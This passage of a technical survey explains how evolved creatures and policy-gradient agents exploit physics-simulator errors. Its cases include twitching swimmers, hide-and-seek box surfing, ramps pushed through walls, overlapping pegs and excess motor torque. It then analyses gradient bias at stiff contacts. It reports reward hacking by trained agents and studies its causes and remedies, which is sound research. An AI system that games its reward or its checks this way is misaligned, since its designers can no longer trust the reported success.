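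Taylor and Massey counted the warnings that MathEngine gave before such failures and stopped a creature's trial when the count exceeded a set number. They also checked for high velocities and stopped any creature that had already blown apart. They don't report that exploding creatures won on distance, so this case shows that evolution reached the fault, but not that creatures benefited from it. Their later experience with MathEngine's successor and with Havok, another commercial engine, suggested that all these engines had weaknesses in some situations. They expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks.

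Two other unwanted results came from the score, so a shorter time step would not have prevented them. Some swimmers gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. Others started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming.

Chaumont, Egli and Adami report no physics exploit in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*. They used the open-source Open Dynamics Engine to evolve walkers and then creatures that threw a block as far as possible. To keep the simulation stable, they allowed each hinge to turn about only one axis. They describe a wide range of throws across 17 runs, including overhead throws, kicks and a somersault that released the block near its highest point. When the block's shape could also evolve, the block became flatter and travelled further.

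Contact errors could still have added distance to some of these throws. One "curiously effective" method hit the block twice with a broad bat, and a coarse simulator can add energy during repeated contact. The program let users switch physics engines, so repeating the best throws in a second engine would have tested this directly, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### Finding a fault and keeping it

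Random variation can find rare faults because a run tests so many creatures. Taylor and Massey typically used 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations and copied the best fifth unchanged, so a run of 100 generations tests about 24,000 new creatures. If one creature in 10,000 triggered a fault, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so would be 3 per cent in the first generation and about 91 per cent over the whole run. Most creatures are altered copies of earlier ones, so the real search tests a narrower range of creatures than this calculation assumes, but it tests variants of high scorers more thoroughly.

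Feldt's quick success fits this account. Overflow requires only a very large force, and many random controllers may produce one. Sims's jumpers probably had to move more precisely to make their corners collide, and selection could refine that movement once a rough version had earned a small score.

Selection can spread an exploit quickly once it appears. In Sims's scheme, only the 60 highest-scoring of 300 creatures survived, and they produced 240 offspring in proportion to their scores. If 59 survivors scored 1 and one creature with an exploit scored 20, that creature would account for about a quarter of the offspring.

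Thomas Ray used the same version of MathEngine as Taylor and Massey but let a person choose the parents. In *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, Ray wanted creatures that provoked strong reactions in viewers. Random variation produced broken joints in both projects, and Taylor and Massey discarded the creatures that went furthest wrong. According to Taylor and Massey, Ray sometimes bred from creatures whose parts flew apart and later returned to their places, but he rejected those that could not recover.

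Each rollout was also scored only on its final result, so selection could keep both Sims's jumpers, which gained their height in a single collision, and Cheney's robots, which drifted forward through many small pushes.

This kind of scoring can also make an exploit harder to displace. To save time, Taylor and Massey stopped a trial halfway if the creature had covered less than a fifth of the distance that the weakest creature in the previous elite covered in a full trial. If every creature in that elite had exploited an error to travel 100 m, a creature that swam without the error would have to cover 20 m in the first half of its trial to be allowed to finish. They did not report this happening, but it follows from their rule.

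The same persistence can keep a population from finding a fault. One-push swimmers often took over early, and Taylor and Massey found that mutations then rarely produced anything better. In Miconi and Channon's experiments, populations tended to settle early on one type of creature and then refine it, and the type differed between runs. Which exploit appears may therefore depend on which creatures happened to be in the first generations.

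### Are these faults typical of evolution?

Cheney's case supports a special link between evolution and simulator exploits much more strongly than the other cases do. A search that can add and remove cells can change the time step, while a search that adjusts only a controller or follows derivatives cannot.

| Exploit | Fault | What the search could change | Possible with a fixed body? |
|---|---|---|---|
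| Twitching swimmers | Integration error | Body and controller | Yes, if the body has small, fast parts |
| Self-hitting jumpers | Collision handling | Body and controller | Yes, if the right corners can meet |
| Vibrating soft robots | Time step set by size, overlap with the ground | Body | Only if the designer chose a small body |
| Wall-walking robots | Engine bug at walls | Controller | Yes, observed |
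| Aircraft brakes | Numerical overflow | Control software | Yes, observed |
| Stacked carbon atoms | Energy model that let atoms coincide | Atom positions | Not applicable |

Evolving a creature's body gives the search more ways to reach a simulator fault, since it can shrink a limb or create a pair of corners that collide. But it has this freedom because the researchers chose to let the body vary. Another optimizer given the twitching swimmer's finished body could still exploit the integration error.

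Evolving the body does not always lead to an exploit that anyone notices. Miconi and Channon evolved bodies and controllers together in 15 runs, with 500 creatures in each population and 500,000 further trials per run. All but one run produced some interesting form of locomotion, and they report no physics exploit. Their settings left less room for one. The time step was 0.01 s, and a joint could turn at no more than 4 radians per second, or about 2.3 degrees per step. They also set the engine's error-reduction parameter to 0.015, so it tries to remove only 1.5 per cent of a position error at each step. For a 1 cm overlap, that correction takes a speed of 1.5 cm/s, compared with 1 m/s to remove the whole overlap in one step.

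Even so, some of their fastest creatures, which they call bouncers, moved by oscillating one or more joints very quickly. This resembles the twitching of Sims's early swimmers, although bouncing is also a legitimate way to move. Rerunning the simulation with a shorter time step would show how much of the speed depended on numerical error.

In another counterexample, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved both the bodies and controllers of crawling robots and built some of them with a 3D printer. Taylor and Massey report that the physical robots behaved much like the simulated ones, with some quantitative differences. The simulator treated every frame as statically stable, so it could not represent running or jumping, but because it did not model momentum, creatures could not gain any through simulation errors.

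The age of the experiments also matters. Sims's date from 1994 and Feldt's from 1997, and Taylor and Massey ran theirs on ordinary personal computers around 2000. Researchers who must run thousands of trials on slow machines have a reason to choose long time steps and simple integrators. A policy-gradient method would have encountered the same errors in those simulators.

The published cases don't show how often evolution finds exploits, since Lehman and colleagues chose them because they were interesting. Someone also had to notice each exploit. Sims's creatures moved impossibly fast, Feldt's brakes succeeded too soon, and Punch's physicists could see that the atoms occupied the same position. An exploit that added 10 per cent to the speed of a natural-looking gait would probably have passed as a good gait, under evolution or any other method.

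## What have policy-gradient agents exploited?

Unlike Sims's creatures, policy-gradient agents usually learn with a fixed body. Their best-known exploits come from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, which OpenAI researchers used to study how competing agents learn to use tools. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the game and its results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, adds details about the agents' tricks.

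### The game and its six strategies

The game runs in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each round places one to three hiders and one to three seekers among randomly generated walls and rooms, with three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The agents are spheres, and at every time step each can apply a horizontal force and a turning force to itself, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

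A round lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move, the hiders prepare, and neither team earns a reward. After that, at each step, the hiders gain 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. Neither team is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the controller in any one update. The agents played against copies of themselves, so their opponents improved at the same rate. Six strategies appeared in order:

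| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the forts ("box surfing") |
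| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort |

Box surfing took about 91 billion time steps to appear, at 240 steps per episode. The agents reached the ramp defence in 34 hours with training batches of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps, but never with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks.

Most of these strategies are surprising but don't exploit errors in the simulator. Using a ramp to climb over a wall would work in the real world, and so would locking the ramp away. In a variant of the game in which hiders protected food, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the trap didn't rely on a simulator error either.

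### Riding on a box

To surf, a seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The seeker then pushes itself toward the fort, and the box moves with it. This works because the game applies an agent's movement force even when the agent isn't touching the ground.

A real robot that stood on a box and held on to it could not move the pair by pushing steadily against the box, just as a creature cannot propel itself by hitting itself. In the game, the force on the agent has no counterpart. If $m$ is the agent's mass, $M$ the box's mass, $F$ the agent's push and $f$ the friction between box and floor, the pair accelerates at

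$$\frac{F - f}{m + M}.$$

If the agent and the box each weigh 10 kg, the friction coefficient is 0.3 and the push is 100 N, then friction is about 59 N and the pair accelerates at about 2 m/s².

The missing reaction force doesn't matter while agents stay on the floor, because a small push on the ground would have no noticeable effect. It helps them only when they stand on something that can slide. The fault is in the game's model of how agents move, so shorter time steps would not remove it. MuJoCo correctly computed the motion for the force that the game applied, although Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator. Surfing still counts as a simulator exploit here, because an accurate model of a self-propelled body would remove the advantage. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had not foreseen it.

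### Ramps through walls, and running away

The hiders also found a contact error. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of hiders pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle. The ramp went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer reach it.

A soft contact model probably explains this, because it lets two bodies overlap more as the load on each contact point grows. If a push of 200 N is shared equally by four contact points, each acting as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the ramp sinks 5 mm into the wall. If the whole push goes through one corner, the ramp sinks 20 mm. That is past the middle of a wall 3 cm thick, so a program that removes overlap by the shortest route would push the ramp out on the far side. This would also explain why the angle mattered.

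Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarized OpenAI's findings, describes another ramp trick, in which seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. A real vehicle can also take off from a ramp, so this description does not show whether a simulator error added to the height.

In the earliest version of the game, the play area had no boundary. Hiders picked up an object to block the seekers' view and ran away with it indefinitely. Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win, but according to Packt Hub's summary, it happened in rare cases. Running away with an object breaks no physical law, so the fault was in the design of the world. The researchers added walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

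### How competition built a long exploit

To surf, a seeker must fetch a box, climb, step across, grab and push, and the seeker loses a point at every timestep until it sees a hider. Such a sequence is hard to learn with a policy gradient because the reward comes late, which makes it difficult to determine which early actions led to it.

PPO as Baker and colleagues used it relies on a second neural network, the value function, which predicts future reward. Training credits an action with the differences between predicted and actual reward that follow it, and a difference $l$ steps later counts with weight

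$$(\gamma\lambda)^l, \qquad \gamma = 0.998, \quad \lambda = 0.95.$$

A surprise 20 steps later therefore counts for 34 per cent of its size, and one 50 steps later for 7 per cent. Longer chains of actions depend on the value function's predictions. Once it predicts a high reward for standing on a box beside a fort, training can reinforce the actions that lead to that position, and later the actions that lead to those. One of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. The value function normally had access to the whole world, including what walls hid from the agents. When the researchers restricted it to what the agents could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got beyond using ramps.

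Competition also contributed to box surfing. Seekers had little reason to ride boxes while they could use ramps. The hiders' defence removed this easier route but left the ramps at the edge of the play area, where seekers could still climb them. By then, seekers had learned to move objects and climb ramps over millions of rounds, so surfing required only a few new actions. This account is inferred from the order of events, but it explains why the exploit appeared so late.

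Competition also limited the exploit once the hiders learned, without instruction from a designer, to lock the boxes. The defence was incomplete because teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box.

Whether the exploit appeared depended on the layout of the world. With random walls, all six strategies emerged, even when one hider faced one seeker and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, but with everything else still random, only four emerged, and surfing did not. The physics engine, training method and batch size were the same in both cases.

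### Pegs that overlap their holes

A robot that assembles parts is more sensitive to contact errors than a hide-and-seek agent because its parts fit together within a fraction of a millimetre. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train a simulated arm to insert pegs into holes with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The paper reports that unwanted overlap between parts is unavoidable in simulators of such tasks and that an agent can exploit it to gain reward.

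If a clearance of 0.5 mm is the difference between the diameters of the hole and the peg, a real round peg must be within 0.25 mm of the hole's centre to enter. A simulator that allows 1 mm of overlap would accept a peg 1.25 mm off. During training, the simulator computed 120 steps per second, the highest rate the team considered practical. A part moving at 10 cm/s therefore travelled about 0.8 mm per step, more than the 0.5 mm clearance.

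Their remedy measures the overlap in every episode. A program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds the greatest depth $d$ at which any of them enters the material around the hole. If $d$ exceeds 1 mm, training ignores the episode's reward. Otherwise it multiplies the reward by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the overlap grows. An episode without overlap keeps its full reward.

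The team tested the 1 mm limit and the weighting together, each one alone, and no correction, running 5,000 simulated trials for each of the four conditions. The combination succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 per cent of trials, depending on how much overlap the count allowed. None of the alternatives exceeded 40 per cent.

The comparison shows that episodes in which parts overlapped interfered with learning, perhaps by rewarding motions that worked only by accident. It does not show that the agent learned to exploit the overlap reliably. If the uncorrected agent had mastered forcing pegs through solid material, it should have done well when every insertion counted, including those with deep overlap, but it still failed most of the time.

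The trained policies fully inserted pegs in 76.7 per cent of trials on the real robot, compared with 88.6 per cent in simulation. They did better with gears on the robot, at 92.5 per cent compared with 82.0 per cent in simulation. The test conditions were not identical, so these differences can't be attributed to simulator error alone. Nearly all the incomplete insertions on the robot came from wedging, in which a tilted part jams in its hole. A simulator that lets parts overlap is likely to underestimate that problem.

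Researchers who train simulated hands often do not measure overlap in the finished behaviour. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* finds that methods which imitate human motion at most check the reference motion for overlap, not the rollouts of the trained policy. It cites Omnigrasp, which reports a grasp success rate of 94.6 per cent and openly omits measures of penetration. *DeVI* (2026) explains that hands are especially vulnerable because a hand holding an object has many contacts at once, and the solver has only limited iterations to resolve them all. An evaluation that does not measure penetration would count a grasp that depends on leftover overlap as a success.

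### A pot that flew too far

In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare a suspected exploit with hardware more directly. They trained two-armed robots in the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, starting from policies learned by imitation. Their policy-gradient method runs eight rollouts from the same starting scene and compares their rewards. In the standard version, a rollout earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

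One policy learned a "shove-cheat", a shortcut in which it shoved a pot and the simulated contact threw the pot unrealistically far. With the real robot, the pot moved much less. The shortcut therefore depended both on how the simulator handled the collision and on a success test that did not check how the pot had moved.

Deng and colleagues added a bonus of up to 0.2 points for the quality of a rollout. In the main experiments, quality depended on the largest force applied to any object other than the target. Because the bonus is less than 1, a rough success still earned more than a gentle failure, and a gentle success earned the most. The bonus suppressed the shortcut, but clean successes on hardware remained rare, with 2, 4 and 6 in three sets of 25 trials. With counts this small, it is hard to judge how much the bonus helped.

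### Friction and motors

Policies can also exploit friction errors, though the gains are less dramatic. An object that slides at 1 m/s stops after 10 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.5 and after 17 cm if it is 0.3. A policy that learned to release an object early on the slippery table would leave it 7 cm short on the rougher one. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) tested learned policies on seven real manipulation tasks, with ten trials for each. Failures typically came either from errors in locating an object or from policies that exploited simulator inaccuracies, such as imperfect friction at the tabletop and at static objects.

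Legged robots depend heavily on the simulated motors. An electric motor produces less torque as it turns faster. In the simplest model, the greatest available torque at speed $\omega$ is

$$\tau_{\max}(\omega) = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right),$$

where $\tau_0$ is the torque at standstill and $\omega_0$ is the speed at which no torque is left. At 80 per cent of that speed, the motor can deliver a fifth of its standstill torque. A simulator with a constant limit would still allow all of it, five times too much, and a controller rewarded for speed would have every reason to use it. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers have added stricter physical constraints to stop policies from exploiting such unphysical behaviour. It argues that simplified motor models are acceptable at low and moderate speeds,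 but misstate the available torque when a robot runs fast for long periods.

Several hardware tests fit this explanation:

- In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), a torque controller trained without a model of the hydraulics lost track of its target torque and became unstable as the commanded speed rose. A position controller trained with such a model was more stable.
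- *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) found that a baseline policy moved its joints differently on the robot than in simulation. Even the improved policy swung its legs too slowly because the simulator did not include the robot's power limits.
- *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) proposes achievable speed as a sensitive measure of the difference between simulation and hardware. The battery's current limit held its ANYmal robot to 3 m/s. Policies trained without actuator models could fail even at low speeds.

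The low-speed failures are a reason not to treat every transfer failure as an exploit. A controller that has adapted to an incorrect motor model will fail on hardware even if the model's error gave it no advantage in simulation. In *ReDex* (2026), policies trained in simulation turned an object over in only 14 per cent of attempts on a real hand and completed 26 per cent of a screwdriver task on average. The paper attributes such failures to errors in contact timing and force, so they are not necessarily exploits. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes an early policy for a four-legged robot that earned a high reward in simulation but could not be reproduced on the physical machine. That is closer to an exploit, but ordinary mismatch between simulator and hardware can also produce a high simulated reward followed by failure.

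Running the unchanged policy in a corrected simulator would help to show whether it relies on a simulator error. For example, the reward for a fast gait that needs impossible torque should drop sharply once the motor limit is in place. A failure on hardware has more possible causes, including sensor noise, delays and calibration errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) also found policies that exploited the errors of a neural network used as a simulator.

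### Which errors suit noisy actions?

A policy gradient can reinforce only behaviour that its noisy actions happen to produce. If a trick needs ten consecutive actions, each at least one standard deviation above the controller's usual output, independent noise produces it about once in 100 million attempts. The 91 billion time steps before box surfing would contain about 900 such sequences. If the trick needs 20 consecutive actions of this kind, the chance of it occurring even once in those steps is about 1 in 100,000.

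An agent is more likely to find an exploit when partial versions of it also earn reward. If a little excess torque gives a little more speed, training shifts the controller toward higher torque and its next noisy actions start from there, so it doesn't have to find the whole exploit by chance. The gain also has to remain when averaged over noisy actions, which should favour simulator errors that work over a wide range of pushes and positions.

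| Exploit | Reward before the trick is complete? | Works when actions vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Excess motor torque | Yes, if speed earns reward at every step | Yes |
| Overlapping pegs | Yes, for moving closer to the target | Probably, within the allowed overlap |
| Box surfing | No | Yes, because any push moves the box |
| Shoved pot | No, only final success counted | Unclear |
| Ramp through a wall | No | Apparently not, because the angle mattered |

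Excess torque fits the pattern best, although the published failures support it only indirectly. Box surfing lacks the early reward, but the value function and the earlier strategies could make up for that. The policy that shoved the pot had already learned from demonstrations how to reach and touch objects, so it did not have to learn this through random noise.

The ramp exploit does not fit the pattern of early reward and wide tolerance for error. Removing the ramp depended on getting the angle right, and the hiders benefited only later, when the seekers had no ramp to climb. The trick could be more tolerant of noise than it sounds, because the hiders could see the ramp's position and correct their push over many time steps, and a corner may guide a ramp into the right orientation. Nobody appears to have measured how precise the push had to be. The case shows that early reward and a wide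 tolerance make an exploit easier to learn but are not strictly necessary.

### Exploits that training rules out

Designers of policy-gradient tasks also remove many behaviours before an agent can learn them. In the Gymnasium Ant, a standard simulated walker that Lupu and colleagues used as the model for their robot, the reward includes a penalty for large actions and an optional penalty for large contact forces. The program also resets the walker to its starting position when it enters a state the designers define as unhealthy. Violent twitching and hard collisions, which helped some of Sims's creatures, would incur penalties here even if the simulator converted them into speed.

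Similar restrictions appear in other tasks. *DeVI* penalizes power use in the fingers, partly to reduce overlap. Tang and colleagues let their policy choose only small changes to the arm's target position, which a separate controller turned into forces. The policy therefore could not directly produce an arbitrary spike in joint torque.

Resets can also hide legitimate behaviour. Walking tasks commonly end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computation and makes it easier to reward the good steps before a fall. Dharna and colleagues point out that this also rules out other ways of moving. They describe a simulated humanoid that learned to travel on its hips after researchers removed the height limit.

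## Why do stiff contacts give misleading gradients?

Unlike policy gradients, an optimizer that works through a differentiable simulator needs the simulator's derivatives, which are least reliable at contacts. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. Near a contact, a slightly larger change can determine whether two bodies touch, which corner they touch at, or whether they stick or slide. The derivative is then a poor guide to the result, even when it is computed correctly.

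In 2022, Suh and colleagues analysed this problem by comparing two ways of estimating the same slope.

### Two estimates of one slope

Let $f(x)$ be the score of a rollout that depends on one control value $x$, such as the speed of a throw. Training adds normally distributed noise $w$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the chosen value $\theta$ and tries to raise the average score, $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(\theta+w)]$. From $N$ noisy rollouts, the first-order and zeroth-order estimates of its slope are

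$$g_1 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f'(\theta+w_i), \qquad g_0 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(\theta+w_i)-b}{\sigma^2}\,w_i .$$

With only one control value, the estimator $g_1$ averages the simulator's derivatives, while $g_0$ uses only the scores and a baseline $b$.

The comparison is fair because both estimates use the same kind of noise. Noise smooths the score, so a zeroth-order method with noise could beat a gradient method without it for that reason alone.

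Suh and colleagues prove that $g_0$ is right on average under mild conditions, even if the score jumps. Their proof for $g_1$ also requires dynamics without jumps and a cost with a continuous derivative, and many contacts break that requirement.

### A step with no slope

Suppose a throw scores 1 if the ball clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't, and the ball clears the wall whenever $x \ge 0$. This is the Heaviside step. The average score is the probability that a noisy throw clears the wall, and its slope is

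$$F'(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which is about 0.40 at the threshold when $\sigma = 1$.

Every sampled derivative is zero, because a tiny change in speed doesn't alter whether a given throw clears the wall. The first-order estimate is therefore zero however many samples are taken. Because the sampled derivatives are all identical, the estimate also appears to have no error.

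The slope of the average comes entirely from throws that cross the threshold. If $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.01, about 0.4 per cent of the throws change from missing to clearing. The zeroth-order estimate includes this effect because throws score 1 when the noise is positive and 0 when it is negative. With 100 samples and the noiseless throw as its baseline, it gives a slope of 0.40 with a typical error of 0.06.

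Physicists often describe the derivative of a step as an infinitely tall, infinitely thin spike with an area of 1. This restores the correct integral, but it doesn't correct an average of samples, because a sample has zero chance of landing exactly on the spike.

### When rare samples carry the slope

Many simulators replace jumps with steep ramps. The first-order estimate is then right on average, but an ordinary number of samples can still give the wrong answer. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A random quantity $z$ has it, with parameters $\beta$, $\Delta$ and $S$, if there is an event $\mathcal{E}$ for which

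$$\Pr[\mathcal{E}] \ge 1-\beta, \qquad \big\|\mathbb{E}[z\mid\mathcal{E}]-\mathbb{E}[z]\big\| \ge \Delta, \qquad \big\|z-\mathbb{E}[z\mid\mathcal{E}]\big\| \le S \ \text{ on } \mathcal{E}.$$

At least a fraction $1-\beta$ of the samples lie within $S$ of a value that is at least $\Delta$ from the true mean. If $\beta$ and $S$ are small and $\Delta$ is large, most batches of samples cluster tightly around the wrong value.

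Their simplest example is a variable that equals $1/\beta$ with probability $\beta$ and is otherwise 0. Its mean is 1 and its variance is $1/\beta - 1$. With $\beta = 0.001$, about 90 per cent of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros, so the estimated mean and variance are both zero. Most of the remaining batches contain a single value of 1,000 and give a mean of 10. Reducing the typical error in the mean to 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples.

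Dry friction produces almost exactly this variable. The friction force changes direction when the sliding velocity passes through zero, and simulators commonly replace this jump with a ramp. The width of the ramp, $\nu$, is the slip tolerance. If the whole change in force counts as 1, the derivative is $1/\nu$ on the ramp and zero elsewhere. For a velocity in the middle of a narrow ramp, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a sample lands on the ramp with a probability of about

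$$\beta = \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

With velocity noise of 10 cm/s, the true slope is about 4 per m/s at each of these tolerances:

| Slip tolerance | Derivative on the ramp | Chance that all 100 samples miss the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/s | 100 per m/s | 2% |
| 1 mm/s | 1,000 per m/s | 67% |
| 0.1 mm/s | 10,000 per m/s | 96% |

In Suh and colleagues' friction simulation, the first-order gradient estimates were zero when there were few samples. As the tolerance $\nu$ narrowed, the variance measured from the samples fell to zero, although the true variance grows in proportion to $1/\nu$. A narrower tolerance also makes the simulated friction more realistic, so improving the friction model can make the gradient estimates worse.

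The shape of a body can have the same effect. A ball that just clears the top corner of a rectangular wall flies on, while a slightly lower one hits the wall. Adding a rounded dome to the top removes this discontinuity in the ball's path, but the path still changes very steeply with where the ball hits.

### A landscape without its cliff

Suh and colleagues also ran gradient descent on small physical problems. In one, the optimizer chose how to throw a ball past a wall that absorbed the impact, and throws were scored by distance. The first-order method made no progress where the score was flat, while the zeroth-order method found the best throw. In the pivoting-bar task, where hits nearer the end transfer more momentum, the first-order method kept moving the hit outward until the ball missed the bar, and it didn't recover. The zeroth-order method settled at a safe distance from the end.

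A simple calculation shows why more iterations would not have helped. Suppose the score equals $x$ as long as $x$ is below 1, where the bar ends, and is 0 beyond it. The slope of the average score is

$$F'(\theta) = \Pr[x<1] - p(1),$$

where $p(1)$ is the probability density of the noisy samples at the edge. The sampled derivatives supply only $\Pr[x<1]$, because they omit the loss from samples that cross the edge. With noise of 0.1, the two estimates lead to very different places:

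- **Zeroth-order.** The optimizer stops at $\theta = 0.83$, where the average score is 0.78.
- **First-order.** The estimate is positive everywhere, so the optimizer keeps increasing $\theta$. At $\theta = 1$ the estimate is 0.5, although the true slope is −3.5. By $\theta = 1.2$, about 98 per cent of the samples miss and the average score is 0.02.

The first-order estimate is the exact slope of a different curve, the average of a score that stays at 1 beyond the edge. Suh and colleagues conclude more generally that the two estimators can converge to different local minima. They argue that a steep but continuous contact can have the same effect when the sample batch is too small. They suggest this may be why zeroth-order reinforcement learning solves some physical tasks on which first-order methods have struggled.

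### Springs, friction and a paddle

Larger experiments separated empirical bias from ordinary variance. In a one-dimensional pushing task, the optimizer chose the forces on one block over 200 time steps to push a second block to a target. Contact was modeled as a damped spring. The first-order method did better with a spring constant of 10, but the zeroth-order method did better with a constant of 1,000.

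Here stiffness made the derivatives large throughout the contact. In the bouncing-ball calculation, for example, the derivative had a size of 300 m/s per metre wherever the ball landed. Large derivatives that vary from sample to sample make the average noisy, so the optimizer needs more samples, but the noise is visible. The variance of the zeroth-order estimate doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives. Suh and colleagues show that it is at most

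$$\frac{B_V^2 B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{Hn}{\sigma^2},$$

where $B_V$ is a limit on the size of the total score, $B_\pi$ a limit on the derivatives of the controller, $H$ the number of time steps and $n$ the number of action values per step. This estimate has its own weakness, since its noise can grow with the length of the task and the number of motors.

In a friction task, the first-order method improved faster than the zeroth-order method at first, but its performance soon collapsed. Its gradient did not include the jump that occurred when one body slid off the other. The zeroth-order method completed the optimization.

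The hardest task was a simple form of tennis, in which a paddle had to bounce balls to a target from many starting positions. The controller had 21 parameters and each rollout lasted 200 steps. The first-order method still missed many balls, even though the simulator calculated when each impact occurred within the time step. For all these tasks, the team had checked the simulator's derivatives by comparing the two estimates on a single-step cost, so incorrect derivatives are unlikely to explain the failures.

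Suh and colleagues tested contacts modeled as springs and contacts whose impact times are calculated. They did not test simulators that solve an optimization problem for the contact forces at each step, as MuJoCo does. They expect stiffness to cause less trouble in those simulators, but jumps caused by the shapes of bodies could remain.

### Mixing the two estimates

First-order estimates are often much more precise in smooth regions, so discarding them everywhere is wasteful. Suh and colleagues therefore combine the two in an α-order estimator,

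$$g_\alpha = \alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

If the samples have variances $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$, the weight that minimizes the variance of the mixture is

$$\alpha = \frac{s_0^2}{s_0^2+s_1^2}.$$

This rule fails at a step, where every sampled derivative is zero. The measured $s_1^2$ is then zero, so the formula gives $\alpha = 1$ and puts all the weight on the wrong estimate.

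To prevent this, the α-order method also limits the disagreement between the estimates. Let $B = |g_1 - g_0|$, let $\epsilon$ be a bound on the sampling error of $g_0$, and let $\delta$ be the error the user will accept. The method requires

$$\epsilon + \alpha B \le \delta,$$

and lowers $\alpha$ until this holds. At the step, $B$ is about 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the largest permitted weight is 0.25, and the mixed estimate is 0.3 instead of zero. If $\epsilon$ alone exceeds $\delta$, the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate.

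The mixed estimator found good solutions in all the tasks above. In the pushing task, it gave more weight to whichever estimate worked better at each stiffness. In tennis, it converged slightly faster than the zeroth-order method alone.

### Is bias or variance the bigger problem?

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and then ran standard control benchmarks. They confirmed that weighting by variance alone fails near jumps. In the wall task, the resulting gradient estimate remained biased near collisions even with 1,000 samples.

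They also found the α-order method hard to tune. The tolerance $\delta$ that worked ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across their tasks. With only ten samples in the wall task, the method set $\alpha$ to zero and discarded useful derivatives. Their alternative checks whether the derivatives vary enough to explain the variation in the scores. It uses the first-order estimate only if

$$s_1^2 + \varepsilon_v \ \ge\ 2(1-c)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,g_1^2,$$

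where $\varepsilon_v$ allows for error in the measured variance and $c$ is a setting that they fixed at 0.3. At the step, with $\sigma = 1$, the left side is zero. The scores are half zeros and half ones, so their variance is 0.25 and the right side is 0.35. The test fails, and the method switches to the zeroth-order estimate. For a straight-line score the right side is negative, so the test passes.

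In the stiff pushing task, Onoda and colleagues' method and the α-order method both produced weights close to those that variance alone would give, although the researchers had expected biased derivatives. This fits the explanation that stiffness in this task makes the derivatives noisy but not biased.

They then trained controllers for a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. They raised the contact stiffness to 10 times the earlier setting for the ant and 50 times for the hopper. With the hopper, the zeroth-order method did better than the first-order method alone. The α-order method did no better than weighting by variance, even after tuning. A variance-based method that calculates a separate weight for every time step and action gave the best results for both the hopper and the ant. If one footfall produces widely varying derivatives, this method can reduce their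 weight without discarding good derivatives from the rest of the stride.

On these benchmarks, controlling variance therefore mattered more than detecting empirical bias. This does not contradict the earlier failures, which Onoda and colleagues reproduced. The evidence covers three simulated tasks and consists mainly of final rewards, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the slope the samples missed. The results may differ because a walker's reward builds up over many contacts, while a throw can depend on a single edge. Commenting on these results, Shu and colleagues add that a benefit from reducing variance does not identify its cause or settle the matter for real robots.

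### Sensitivity over long rollouts

A gradient can also become unreliable even when no single contact is very steep. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so each step can enlarge or shrink the effect of an early change in the state. Over 1,000 steps, a small difference grows to about 21,000 times its original size if each step enlarges it by 1 per cent, and shrinks to about 0.004 per cent of its original size if each step reduces it by 1 per cent.

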